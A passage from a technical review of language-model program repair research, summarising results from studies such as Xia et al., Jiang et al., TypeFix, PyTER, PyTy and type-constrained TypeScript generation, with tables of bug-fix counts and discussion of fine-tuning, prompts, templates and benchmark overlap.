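The larger study by Xia and colleagues covered nine models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters. It used both versions of Defects4J, QuixBugs in Java and Python, and ManyBugs, a collection of real bugs in C projects. The next-token models rewrote whole functions, the infilling models filled in the faulty chunk, and both kinds wrote single lines. Only Codex ran in all three settings. Each model generated 200 patches per bug in each of its settings.

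The whole-function setting was few-shot, with two worked fixes in the prompt, and the other two settings showed no examples. These are the numbers of bugs that three of the models fixed correctly:

| Benchmark | CodeT5, infilling | InCoder (6.7 billion parameters), infilling | Codex, infilling | Codex, whole function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J 1.2 | 6 of 154 | 37 of 154 | 62 of 154 | 63 of 255 |
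| Defects4J 2.0 | 12 of 159 | 37 of 159 | 56 of 159 | 49 of 228 |
| QuixBugs, Java | 10 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 34 of 37 | 32 of 40 |
| QuixBugs, Python | 7 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| ManyBugs | 2 of 23 | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 of 39 |

Codex did well with or without examples, while CodeT5 did badly throughout. Across all three settings combined, Codex fixed 99 of the 255 Defects4J 1.2 bugs that lie within one function. AlphaRepair, the best earlier tool, fixed 67, although it could generate up to 5,000 patches per bug and Codex generated at most 600. All nine models together fixed 109.

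Codex drew on knowledge from outside programming for some of its patches. One faulty function computed p-values for a statistical test and lost precision when an intermediate value was very close to 1. Codex rewrote the calculation in a more stable form, a change that no common fix template covers. Xia and colleagues attribute this fix to descriptions of such tests in the general text Codex was trained on.

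Five of the models are open copies of GPT-3's design trained on the same data. In the whole-function setting on Defects4J 1.2, the number of bugs they fixed rose steadily with size, from 6 at 125 million parameters to 18 at 20 billion. Codex fixed 63 with a listed size of 12 billion, probably because only 7.6% of the open models' training data was code from GitHub. Training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as size, although Codex's true size is uncertain.

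The code after the fault also helped. Codex fixed 132 of 246 one-line bugs when it saw only the code before the fault, and 153 when it saw both sides. CodeT5 gained little from seeing both sides. Across the five sets of one-line bugs, it fixed 33, while the smallest next-token model, with about half as many parameters, fixed 32 from only the code before the fault.

An earlier, smaller study by Prenner, Babii and Robbes tested Codex only on QuixBugs, using whole functions. According to Xia and colleagues, it found Codex competitive with trained repair tools in Python but worse in Java.

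### Before and after fine-tuning

CodeT5's poor results could mean that it knew little about correct code, or knew a good deal but couldn't express it as a patch. *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bears on this question because it compares ten models before and after fine-tuning. The study used 442 Java bugs, each with one continuous faulty chunk, and gave the models the chunk's location. Each model had ten attempts per bug, because an earlier survey found that 93% of developers would review no more than ten patches. The fine-tuning data contained about 129,000 bug fixes from GitHub.

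Each cell gives the number of correct fixes before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Defects4J 1.2 (130 bugs) | Defects4J 2.0 (108) | QuixBugs (40) | HumanEval-Java (164) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, 60 million parameters | 1 → 19 | 2 → 15 | 3 → 14 | 3 → 41 | 9 → 89 |
| CodeT5, 220 million | 0 → 30 | 4 → 17 | 0 → 15 | 5 → 54 | 9 → 116 |
| CodeT5, 770 million | 1 → 33 | 1 → 19 | 3 → 19 | 6 → 54 | 11 → 125 |
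| PLBART, 140 million | 13 → 25 | 9 → 13 | 11 → 15 | 39 → 41 | 72 → 94 |
| PLBART, 400 million | 13 → 29 | 8 → 17 | 12 → 17 | 52 → 48 | 85 → 111 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 4 → 23 | 3 → 20 | 7 → 18 | 30 → 52 | 44 → 113 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 11 → 32 | 4 → 23 | 15 → 18 | 49 → 53 | 79 → 126 |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 11 → 38 | 8 → 23 | 16 → 18 | 46 → 52 | 81 → 131 |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 10 → 27 | 10 → 24 | 14 → 18 | 40 → 64 | 74 → 133 |
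| InCoder, 6 billion | 16 → 41 | 15 → 28 | 15 → 22 | 59 → 70 | 105 → 161 |

(Jiang and colleagues print 96 as the smallest CodeGen's total after fine-tuning, but their four benchmark figures add up to 113.)

Without any repair training, six of the ten models fixed more bugs than KNOD, the best conventional repair tool in the comparison, which fixed 61. The smallest CodeGen model fixed 44, and the three CodeT5 models fixed far fewer than KNOD. After fine-tuning, the mid-sized CodeT5 model fixed almost 13 times as many bugs. Jiang and colleagues suspect that CodeT5 had learned general programming knowledge in pre-training, but that its mixture of pre-training tasks left it unable to write reasonable patches before fine-tuning.

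A comparison with Recoder suggests that pre-training helps with repair. Jiang and colleagues took their fine-tuning data from Recoder's developers. Recoder, which learns from such bug fixes without general pre-training, fixed 52 of the 442 bugs, while the mid-sized CodeT5 model fixed 116 after fine-tuning. Their networks also differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of what pre-training contributed. CodeT5 also didn't need the whole dataset. On HumanEval-Java, its largest version fixed 59 bugs after training on 10,000 examples and 54 after training on the full dataset.

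Jiang and colleagues found that every model without fine-tuning fixed fewer bugs when the prompt included the faulty line as a comment, so they showed that line only to the fine-tuned models. The mid-sized CodeT5 model dropped from 9 fixes to 2, the smaller PLBART from 72 to 36, and the larger InCoder from 105 to 99. In one function that swaps upper and lower case, InCoder repeated the faulty line. Pre-training on snapshots of code had done little to teach these models to treat a line in the prompt as a mistake.

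Hiding the faulty line sometimes helped because the models could write a correct one based on what the function was for. In QuixBugs, the last line of a greatest common divisor function wrongly calls `gcd(a % b, b)`. Several models without fine-tuning wrote the standard `gcd(b, a % b)` from the function's name and first line. The conventional tools, which made small changes to the faulty line such as replacing `a % b` with `a`, all failed.

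Fine-tuning could also teach models to make small edits where a bug needed larger ones. One HumanEval-Java function sorts number words such as "three" by value and includes a dictionary that maps words to numbers. Without fine-tuning, PLBART, CodeGen and InCoder models used the dictionary to sort correctly. After fine-tuning, they made small changes to the faulty call to `sort` and got it wrong, because they had learned from data that mostly contained small edits.

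Jiang and colleagues could not fine-tune Codex because OpenAI had not released its weights. Even without fine-tuning, Codex fixed 173 of the 442 bugs, more than any of their fine-tuned models, although some of the fixes may have been in its training data.

### Fine-tuning with newer models

Two years later, full fine-tuning often made newer models worse. Macháček, Grishina and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair*, reused Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning data and trained for three passes instead of one. They again allowed ten attempts per bug but counted plausible patches, not correct ones, and they did not show the faulty line. These are some of their results before and after fine-tuning:

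| Model | QuixBugs (40 bugs) | HumanEval-Java (163) | Defects4J (219) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, 770 million parameters | 2 → 16 | 2 → 47 | 4 → 72 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 13 → 11 | 44 → 36 | 20 → 64 |
| StarCoder, 1 billion | 22 → 13 | 69 → 49 | 62 → 71 |
| StarCoder, 3 billion | 32 → 11 | 94 → 37 | 63 → 63 |
| DeepSeekCoder, 1.3 billion | 33 → 15 | 94 → 64 | 72 → 80 |

Without fine-tuning, DeepSeekCoder fixed far more bugs than the fine-tuned CodeT5 on the two sets of small programs, even though it has less than twice as many parameters as the largest CodeT5. Its training data may have included some of these public benchmarks. Still, newer models evidently already contain much of what CodeT5 had to learn through fine-tuning.

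Macháček and colleagues blame overfitting and a mismatch between the fine-tuning data and the benchmarks. After three passes over the fine-tuning data, DeepSeekCoder exactly reproduced 82% of the fixes it had trained on, but only 26% of the held-out fixes from the same collection. Fine-tuning helped more on Defects4J than on the small programs, perhaps because both Defects4J and the fine-tuning data come from real Java projects. They got better results when they froze the model and trained only a small set of added parameters, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the model.

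All six of the newer models, versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeekCoder and StarCoder, also produced more plausible fixes on Defects4J when the input included the faulty line. The largest DeepSeekCoder, with 6.7 billion parameters, went from 89 plausible fixes to 103. CodeT5 and the smaller CodeGen models usually did worse with the line included, as they had in the earlier study.

Pull-request data still improved repair in the 2026 studies of mid-training, so these results don't show that training on fixes has become useless. But model developers now do much of this training before release, so users of late 2026 systems seldom face the choice that Jiang and colleagues studied.

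### Location hints

Most of the figures above assume the bug's location is already known. When Xia and Zhang replaced the true location with a list of 40 suspicious lines from a fault-finding tool, AlphaRepair's total on Defects4J 1.2 fell from 74 to 50, partly because it had to spread its attempts over more lines. TBar's total fell from 68 to 42, so the model-based AlphaRepair lost a somewhat smaller share of its fixes.

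In the whole-function setting, the prompt identifies the faulty function but not the faulty line. Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models*, tested 13 newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, on real bugs in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. They found that repair success fell drastically when an automatic tool could not reliably identify the faulty function. Given the right function, the models performed well even on bugs that needed changes in several places.

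Telling the model which line is faulty can even be worse than giving it no hint. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, tested a version of Codex that edits programs according to instructions. The bugs came from Codex's own wrong answers to 67 programming-contest problems, all published after its training data ended. Of 335 wrong answers, 191 used an unsuitable algorithm and 37 had syntax errors, which left 107 that needed more limited changes.

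Codex produced 15 correct patches when the instruction was just "Fix bug in the program", 11 when it gave the number of a suspicious line, and 16 when it quoted that line. TBar produced 9 and Recoder 11. A statistical tool had chosen the suspicious lines, so many of them were probably correct. Half of the 16 patches changed code outside the quoted line, which conventional tools can't do. A line number is also a poor way to identify a line for a model that reads code as a sequence of tokens, and Fan and colleagues suggest that quoted text helps the model match the relevant statement.

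### Worked examples and error messages

*Repair Is Nearly Generation*, by Joshi, Cambronero Sanchez and colleagues, gives the clearest measurements of what examples contribute. Its system, RING, uses Codex to fix small mistakes that a compiler or similar checker can detect, such as syntax errors, in six languages. RING's prompt includes the checker's error message and examples of programs that produced similar messages, each paired with its fixed version. The table shows the share of programs fixed by the top-ranked answer from RING, from a specialised tool for each language, and from Codex when its prompt contained only the broken program and a request to fix it.

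| Language | Specialised tool | Codex alone | RING, fixed examples | RING, chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel formulas | 71% | 60% | 76% | 82% |
| Power Fx (a Microsoft formula language) | 85% | 47% | 70% | 71% |
| JavaScript | 59% | 19% | 43% | 46% |
| Python | 92% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
| C | 55% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| PowerShell | none | 10% | 15% | 18% |

The specialised JavaScript tool worked on short excerpts, but fixed only 9% when given the longer code that RING received. For Python and C, a fix also counted as successful if it was small and removed the error, even if the program still didn't work correctly.

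Adding the error message and the same examples for every bug to the prompt improved on Codex alone by 4 to 24 points. Choosing examples to match the error added another 1 to 8 points. Codex's weights didn't change, so the gains drew on abilities it already had, though the examples may also have shown it the exact edit. In one case, RING retrieved an example with the same outdated Python 2 syntax as the broken program, and both needed the same pair of brackets removed.

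Low scores on PowerShell suggest a limit to what prompting can do. Joshi and colleagues think that Codex's training data contained few PowerShell commands. Codex also gave lower probabilities to its repairs in less popular languages, even when those repairs succeeded. If they are right, examples in the prompt help a model use what it has learned about a language but can't make up for too little training on it.

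Error messages from failing tests also help. Campos and colleagues tested 13 models with and without these messages, and every model repaired substantially more bugs with them. The messages show what the program should have done, which may not be clear from the code.

### Tests and repeated attempts

Sampling more patches per bug also produces more fixes. When Xia and colleagues raised the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 per bug, the larger InCoder model's fixes rose from 21 to 25 on one-line Defects4J 2.0 bugs and from 27 to 32 on the Python version of QuixBugs. Adding templates like AlphaRepair's raised these counts to 39 and 37. On Defects4J 1.2, fixes rose from 37 to 64 and then to 78, but the later runs also attempted bugs with several faulty places, so the extra samples don't explain the whole rise.

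Testing CodeT5 with few attempts can greatly understate how many bugs it can fix. Jiang and colleagues allowed its medium-sized version ten attempts and found no correct fix for any QuixBugs program in Java. Xia and colleagues allowed 200 and found ten correct fixes. The two teams also generated their patches differently, but the larger number of attempts probably explains most of the gap.

On Excel formulas and Power Fx, Codex could usually write the right repair without help, and the examples and messages in RING's prompt mainly helped it rank that repair first. On Excel, Codex alone ranked the right repair first 60% of the time and had it among its top 50 answers 88% of the time. RING raised these figures to 82% and 92%, gains of 22 and 4 points. On Power Fx, the gains were 24 and 3 points. On JavaScript, RING had the right repair among its top 50 answers 64% of the time, against 39% for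 Codex alone, so there the prompt helped Codex write repairs that it had rarely produced at all.

Generating 50 answers helps a user only if there is some way to recognise the right one. Tests catch many wrong patches, but not all. On Defects4J 1.2, when Codex rewrote whole functions, it produced a plausible patch (one that passes the tests) for 102 bugs and a correct one for 63. When it was given the location and had to fill in only the faulty chunk, the figures were 77 and 62, so fewer bugs had a plausible patch but no correct one. Fan and colleagues' contest problems came with only one to three public tests each. TBar produced 38 patches that passed these tests, but 29 of them failed the contest site's private tests.

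Campos and colleagues' 13 models together fixed 542 of 712 bugs, but they took about 195,000 patches to do it, or roughly 270 per bug. Different models did best in different languages, so no single model came close to covering the whole set. Campos and colleagues contrast such totals with the first international program-repair competition, held in 2024, which used new bugs and strict computing limits. Its best tool for Java correctly fixed 5 of 50 bugs, and many entrants fixed none.

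## Repairing Python type errors with CodeT5 and Codex

Many fixes for Python type errors follow a few patterns, such as converting a value or checking its type first. Researchers can give a model the pattern and test whether it fills in the rest, which makes it easier to separate what the model knows from what the repair tool adds. Peng and colleagues did this with CodeT5 in a tool called TypeFix, and compared TypeFix with Codex and a rule-based tool on the same bugs.

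### Type errors and the rule-based tool PyTER

This function fails when a caller passes a number as the price:

```python
def receipt_line(item, price):
    return item + ": " + price
```

The call `receipt_line("tea", "3.50")` works, but `receipt_line("tea", 3)` stops with a type error because `+` can't join text and a number. Python checks types only while a program runs, so the fault stays hidden until a call triggers it. In *PyTER*, Oh and Oh (2022) found that type errors made up about 30% of mentions of Python's five most common exceptions, both on Stack Overflow and in GitHub issues. In their benchmarks, developers took 82 days on average to fix a reported type error.

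Their tool, PyTER, uses no language model. It compares the types that variables hold in failing and passing test runs. Here `item` is text in both runs, but `price` is a whole number in the failing run and text in the passing one, so PyTER suspects `price`. If the passing tests never reach the relevant code, it infers the intended type from the way the program combines the variable with others. It then tries nine hand-written templates, which convert the value, handle the bad case separately or add a type check to a condition. For this bug, a conversion template gives:

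```python
    if isinstance(price, int):
        price = str(price)
```

PyTER correctly fixed 45 of 93 bugs in TypeBugs, a benchmark that Oh and Oh built, and 18 of 57 type errors in BugsInPy. With the same templates but without most of the type analysis, it fixed only 23 and 8. Oh and Oh had studied the TypeBugs fixes when they wrote the templates, so PyTER's TypeBugs score probably overstates how well it repairs unfamiliar bugs.

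One of their examples, a bug in the scikit-learn library, shows the weakness of treating the developer's fix as the standard. The developer converted a value from bytes to text just before the line that crashed. PyTER converted it earlier, which also protected a second function that would have failed on bytes.

### How TypeFix mines templates from past fixes

Nine templates can't cover every kind of type error. Peng and colleagues therefore collected 8,722 accepted pull requests containing the phrase "fix type error" and extracted 10,981 fixes from them, excluding commits that changed more than 50 lines. TypeFix differs from GAMMA mainly in that it turns these fixes into templates automatically, while GAMMA uses a predefined set (*A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair*, 2024).

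TypeFix parses the code before and after each fix into syntax trees, whose nodes are pieces of the program such as calls, operators and names. It removes the parts the two trees share, leaving the edit. It stores the edit with the rest of the statement and any nearby statements that use the same variables, because this context helps identify where the edit applies.

A template this specific would rarely fit a new bug, so TypeFix repeatedly merges the most similar ones and replaces their differences with holes. For two edit trees with N₁ and N₂ nodes, the distance is

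d = 1 − 2m / (N₁ + N₂),

where m is the number of matching pairs of nodes, compared from the root downwards. TypeFix also computes a looser distance, in which two nodes match if they are of the same kind, whatever their values. Take the conversions `str(x)` and `int(x)`. Each has three nodes, for the call, the function's name and the argument. Two of the three match exactly, so d = 1 − 4/6 = 1/3. All three match in kind, so the looser distance is 0. TypeFix merges such pairs first, here into `____(x)`, because the merged template loses only a name.

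It generalises the surrounding code before it generalises the edit, which keeps the edit specific for as long as possible. This produces a set of trees, each with its most general template at the root and the original fixes at the leaves. Peng and colleagues discarded the rare trees, leaving 149.

For a new bug, TypeFix moves down each template tree to the most specific template that still fits the faulty code. It ranks the matches, preferring templates that leave less for the model to predict. If templates offer different repairs for the same faulty pattern, it puts the one developers used most often first. CodeT5, with its weights unchanged, then fills in the blanks, as it did with masked spans in pre-training. TypeFix discards patches with syntax errors and tests the rest, and Peng and colleagues read those that passed.

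### The Scrapy bug

Scrapy is a Python library for collecting data from websites. One of its bugs lies in code that prepares a user name and password for a server:

```python
user_pass = '%s:%s' % (unquote(user), unquote(password))
creds = base64.b64encode(user_pass).strip()
```

The first line produces text, but `b64encode` accepts only bytes in Python 3. The developer fixed this by wrapping the whole right-hand side of the first line in `to_bytes(...)`, a conversion function defined in Scrapy.

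During clustering, TypeFix had generalised a variable-conversion template to cover any expression. It applied this template to the bug to produce `user_pass = ____('%s:%s' % (unquote(user), unquote(password)))`, and CodeT5 filled the blank with `to_bytes`.

Codex came close to a correct fix, but its patch made the necessary conversion to bytes in the wrong place. It converted `user` and `password` separately, before the faulty line. Formatting with a text pattern always produces text, so `b64encode` would still receive the wrong type. Peng and colleagues suspect that Codex did this because programmers convert single variables much more often than whole expressions.

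AlphaRepair, which has CodeBERT fill blanks in the faulty line, replaced the function name `unquote` with `ascii`. Its general masks replace parts of a line or extend a condition, but none of them wraps an existing expression in a call. PyTER converted `creds`, but the crash happens earlier, while Python is computing `creds`. PyTER also could not have generated `to_bytes`, since its conversion templates use only built-in types such as `int` and `str`.

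According to Oh and Oh, the same commit also had to fix a later line that joined text to the encoded bytes. Peng and colleagues split commits like this into separate bugs and removed duplicates, so they count 109 bugs in TypeBugs and 54 in BugsInPy.

CodeT5's answer is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it might seem, because the model may have picked the name `to_bytes` from nearby code rather than recalled a fact about Scrapy. The name probably appeared elsewhere in the file, since a one-line patch that calls the function would crash unless the file already imported it. Peng and colleagues also credit the model's ability to use the surrounding code.

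### What the templates added

Each cell gives the number of bugs with a correct patch, then the number with a plausible one:

| Tool | What it had besides the model | TypeBugs (109) | BugsInPy (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 alone | Nothing; it rewrote the faulty line | 19 / 41 | 6 / 20 |
| TypeFix | CodeT5 with mined templates | 55 / 76 | 26 / 41 |
| Codex | Three worked examples in the prompt | 39 / 46 | 17 / 28 |
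| AlphaRepair | CodeBERT with general masks | 19 / 46 | 5 / 21 |
| PyTER | Nine hand-written templates and no model | 41 / 59 | 15 / 22 |
| CoCoNuT | A translation model trained on bug fixes | 5 / 21 | 6 / 19 |

CodeT5 on its own fixed fewer than half as many bugs as PyTER. With the mined templates (TypeFix), it fixed about three times as many on TypeBugs and four times as many on BugsInPy as it did alone. PyTER still fixed 10 bugs in TypeBugs and 5 in BugsInPy that TypeFix missed. PyTER also had a harder task, since it appears to have searched for the faulty line itself, while TypeFix and Codex were given the line.

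Peng and colleagues sorted the templates by what they do to the faulty code and switched them on one kind at a time, in the order shown:

| Kind of template | Effect | Extra fixes, TypeBugs | Extra fixes, BugsInPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Puts new code beside the old, such as a type check before the failing line | 11 | 3 |
| Remove | Deletes code | 1 | 0 |
| Replace | Swaps code for something different | 6 | 4 |
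| Insert | Keeps the old code inside something larger, as `to_bytes(...)` does | 18 | 13 |

Add and Insert templates account for 45 of the 56 extra fixes, which makes sense because developers often repair type errors by adding a check or a conversion. Each bug counts only toward the first kind of template that fixes it, so a different order might have changed the split.

Insert templates produced 31 of the 56 extra repairs, although they came from only 1,648 of the 10,981 past fixes (15%). Replace templates came from 56% of the past fixes but produced 10 of the extra repairs. This is probably because an Insert template keeps the faulty code, so CodeT5 often has to predict only a function name or a short condition, while a Replace template leaves it more code to write.

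### Form and content

These results suggest that CodeT5 could often fill in the content of an edit but seldom chose its form. This fits its pre-training, which taught it to restore missing code but included no edits. The knowledge of how developers repair type errors came from the 10,981 past fixes and was stored in the templates, outside the model.

CodeT5 often failed to supply even the content for a template. The mined templates matched the developer's patch for 83 bugs in TypeBugs and 40 in BugsInPy, but TypeFix fixed only 55 and 26, so it failed on at least 42 bugs for which it had a suitable template. In one bug from the data library pandas, the fix was to extend a condition with `and not is_scalar(right)`. Extending a condition is a common repair, and TypeFix had the pattern, but CodeT5 did not produce `is_scalar`. Some of the other failures may have happened because the right template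 was ranked too low. CodeT5 was not responsible for failures on bugs with no matching template, such as one in the workflow tool Airflow where the developer replaced a list comprehension with a single attribute.

The baseline is also a problem, because without templates CodeT5 had to replace the entire faulty line, including the parts that were correct. Part of the gain may come from keeping most of the line, which would help with any kind of bug. AlphaRepair's score suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since AlphaRepair also keeps parts of the line and did no better than CodeT5 without templates, although it runs on a different model. Templates also give a tool more candidate fixes to test, and Peng and colleagues did not compare the two versions of CodeT5 with equal numbers of candidates.

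Without templates, Codex correctly fixed 56 bugs across the two benchmarks, compared with 25 for CodeT5. Its patches were also unusually reliable on TypeBugs, where 39 of the 46 plausible ones were correct. But its prompt contained three examples of bugs with their fixes, which may have conveyed the form of an edit as well as the task. Peng and colleagues did not run Codex without examples or have it fill TypeFix's templates. Giving Codex the templates would be the more informative test, because it would show whether prescribing the form of a patch still helps a model that already writes better patches than CodeT5.

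Peng and colleagues list Codex at 12 billion parameters, about 55 times as many as CodeT5, and the version they used may have been larger. Size probably helped Codex, but larger models are not always better at repair. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models tended to repair more bugs, but that CodeLlama, which had extra training on code, consistently beat a larger general model from the same family. Some smaller models also fixed bugs that larger ones missed. CodeT5 with templates fixed 16 more bugs than Codex on TypeBugs and 9 more on BugsInPy, so a good set of templates made up for a large difference in size on type errors.

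Oh and Oh built TypeBugs from pull requests made between 2016 and 2021, so the fixed code was public and may have been in Codex's training data, which could inflate Codex's score. Overlap with the training data can't easily explain the gain from templates, because the same CodeT5 produced the results with and without them. But some templates could have come from fixes that are also in TypeBugs, since both collections were built by searching GitHub for type-error fixes, and Peng and colleagues do not describe a check for overlap.

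The benchmarks also draw heavily on a few projects. Pandas supplies 48 of the 109 bugs in TypeBugs and 19 of the 54 in BugsInPy. In BugsInPy, Codex and TypeFix each fixed 10 of the 12 Scrapy bugs, but TypeFix fixed 16 of the other 42 bugs and Codex only 7. The gap between the tools could therefore be larger or smaller on a broader sample of projects.

### Static type errors and transfer from JavaScript

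Many Python projects now use static type checkers, which compare the code with its annotations without running it. For instance, a checker would report an error for a parameter annotated as `str` with a default value of `None`. The usual fix is to change the annotation to `Optional[str]`, which allows both strings and `None`.

Chow, Di Grazia and Pradel (2024), in *PyTy*, studied 125 fixes for Python type errors. In 71% of them, the type checker's message named the type that the developer used in the fix, and more than half of the fixes were on the line that the checker reported. The checker's output therefore often gives a repair tool the type to use and the line to change.

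To build PyTy, a model that repairs Python type errors, Chow and colleagues started with commits that had removed 32,330 type errors. They reduced each commit to the smallest change that removed one error, and after filtering they had 2,766 fixes. This is very little for fine-tuning, so they began with TFix, a version of the text model T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 104,804 JavaScript fixes for warnings from a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. They then fine-tuned TFix on the Python fixes. The version of TFix they used has 220 million parameters, like CodeT5.

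PyTy receives the kind of error, the checker's message and the faulty code. It generates up to 50 candidates and returns the first that removes the error without causing a new one. The table gives results on 281 errors that the model had not trained on:

| Model | Removed the error, first answer | Removed the error, 50 answers | Matched the developer exactly, first answer | Matched the developer exactly, 50 answers |
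|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTy | 50.9% | 85.4% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| T5 fine-tuned on the Python fixes only | 47.3% | 71.2% | 30.2% | 48.8% |
| TFix without Python fine-tuning | 4.6% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 34.1% | 39.1% | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 21.9% | 26.0% | 10.3% | 14.5% |

Training on JavaScript fixes helped PyTy repair Python, but only after fine-tuning on Python fixes. Without that step TFix was almost useless, even in a larger version with 770 million parameters. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the difference in syntax and to TFix never having trained on type errors. Part of the failure also came from TFix's tokenizer, which discards the amount of white space that determines a Python program's structure. Chow and colleagues had added special tokens to preserve it, but TFix ran without them. When they left those tokens out of PyTy, the share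 of errors that its first answer removed fell from 50.9% to 17.8%.

PyTy's first answer matched the developer's fix twice as often as GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was a much larger model. GPT-4's prompt had the error message and the faulty line but no examples, and most of the general models' successful fixes changed a single token. Exact matching also favours a model trained on developers' fixes, but PyTy led by a wide margin on removing errors too. TypeFix likewise found that a small model with access to past type-error fixes beat a much larger one without them, though its model got those fixes through templates rather than training.

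Removing a type checker's error is a weaker test of a fix than passing a project's tests, since the checker doesn't check whether the program does what it should. In one bug, a program assigned a value of the wrong type to a global variable, `Bot`. PyTy's patch assigned the value to a new variable, `new_Bot`, instead. This removed the error, but `Bot` never received its new value. Still, Chow and colleagues sent 30 of PyTy's fixes to open-source projects, and developers had accepted 20 by the time the paper appeared.

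PyTy's scores are a poor guide to results on TypeBugs, because the two kinds of error hardly overlap. PyTER's templates could express only 15 of the 281 fixes in PyTy's test set. Only 11 of PyTER's 93 bugs had a fix of the kind PyTy can make, which is a change in one place that includes the reported error. Most of the 93 were in functions without annotations, which the checker skips.

### Enforcing type rules while a model writes

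A type checker can also guide a model as it generates code. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that about 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from six open models were type errors, and the rest were syntax errors. They therefore built a system that blocks any token that would make a type error unavoidable.

An ordinary checker can't do this because it judges finished programs, and a half-written program nearly always looks wrong to it. The system instead needs to know whether some continuation would make the program valid. If L is the set of well-typed programs, the acceptable beginnings are

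Lᵖ = { s : there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }.

The model proposes a token. If adding it keeps the program in Lᵖ, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system sets the token's probability to zero and samples again.

In one example, the partial program ended with `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number and `parseInt` required a string. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is a type error. The system searched for operations that turn a number into a string and found the method `toString`, among others. After the system ruled out the original continuation, CodeLlama generated `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

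Mündler and colleagues tested type constraints on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. When the models wrote new functions, the constraints cut compilation errors by more than half but raised the number of correct programs by only 3.5% in relative terms. Most wrong programs evidently had faults that type rules can't catch.

The gain was 37% on repair, where the models had to fix programs that did not compile, given the compiler's message. The smallest model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, went from 11.6% to 20.9% correct on HumanEval, and the strongest, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, went from 65.4% to 71.2%. The broken programs were the models' own failed attempts, and the mistakes in them may differ from those of human programmers.

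The smallest Gemma model's first proposal was acceptable for 99.4% of tokens, so pre-training had taught it to follow type rules nearly all the time. But a program contains many tokens, and one type error is enough to stop it compiling. When the system had to intervene, the stronger models often recovered. Of 21 programs from Qwen2.5 that compiled only after an intervention, 15 were also correct. In those 15 cases, Qwen2.5 could produce a correct program but had ranked a wrong token higher. Similarly, in the activation-steering experiments on type annotations, a small change to the model's activations was often enough to restore a correct prediction.

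Blocking invalid code can also derail a model. When the system stopped CodeLlama from calling `sort` on a number, the model wrote `toString` and then kept chaining text operations until it ran out of space. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP. The system covers only part of TypeScript and needs the model's next-token probabilities, which commercial APIs don't fully provide. The method would be harder to use on the bugs in TypeBugs, because Python code without annotations gives it few type rules to enforce.

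### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies cover newer models, but none repeats the TypeFix comparison, and their models are behind the best of late 2026. Mündler and colleagues cite tests of writing new code rather than repairing it. On hard Rust tasks, 18% of programs from OpenAI's o1-mini failed to compile, compared with 27% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39% from DeepSeek R1. For OCaml and Haskell, which also have strict type systems but are rarer in training data, the rates were 40 to 60% for every model.

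*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) tested general-purpose models on errors in students' OCaml programs. Type errors were harder for the models to repair than syntax errors but easier than logic errors. Neither the models nor specialised tools for type errors were clearly better. According to the paper, the models also fall short of PyTy's 85.4%, but the comparison is doubtful because PyTy's figure comes from professional Python code and allows 50 attempts per error.

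Small models still do badly on some type errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) tested LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral on 349 bugs of nine kinds. Both reached about 60% on missing checks for `None`, which follow a familiar pattern. Accuracy was lowest on type conversions, the kind of repair that the Scrapy bug needed, and fell below the 21.7% and 16.7% that the two models scored on bugs involving several interacting parts.

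*RepoDebug* (2025) reports that models were generally worse at stating where an error was than at generating a plausible fix, and that they often changed unrelated code as well. For type errors, a type checker or crash report can supply at least part of the location.

*PySTAAR* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), the successor to PyTER, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out lines that might cause type errors and write tests for them, while PyTER's templates produce the patches. In CrowdQuake, a South Korean earthquake-monitoring system that had no test suite, it detected 49 type errors and repaired 46. It also repaired one recent error from each of three TypeBugs projects, though in pandas it had to generate 2,083 candidate patches, of which 26 passed its checks.

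The 46 repairs are closer to plausible patches than to correct ones. The system checks each patch against tests written by GPT-4o and confirms that the function still returns the same type, so a test with a wrong expected result could let a wrong patch pass. The 49 errors include only those the system detected. The study shows that a model's knowledge of likely errors can replace a missing test suite. Oh and colleagues did not have GPT-4o write patches, so the study does not show whether a newer model still needs templates.

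The annotations may also be wrong. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) argues that earlier repair work assumes they are correct, although code changes often leave them out of date. This is not entirely true of PyTy, since many of the fixes it learned from change an annotation. But it does apply to type-constrained generation, which enforces every annotation. If a programmer has changed a function to return a number but forgotten to update an annotation that specifies a string, the system will block the correct code and push the model towards converting the number to a string unnecessarily.

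## Whether models know a fix or have memorised it

Most of the bugs in the repair studies, and their fixes, had been public for years before the models finished training. When Codex repaired a Defects4J bug, it may have worked out the fix from the code or reproduced a patch from its training data, and only the first ability helps with new bugs.

### What separates memory from knowledge

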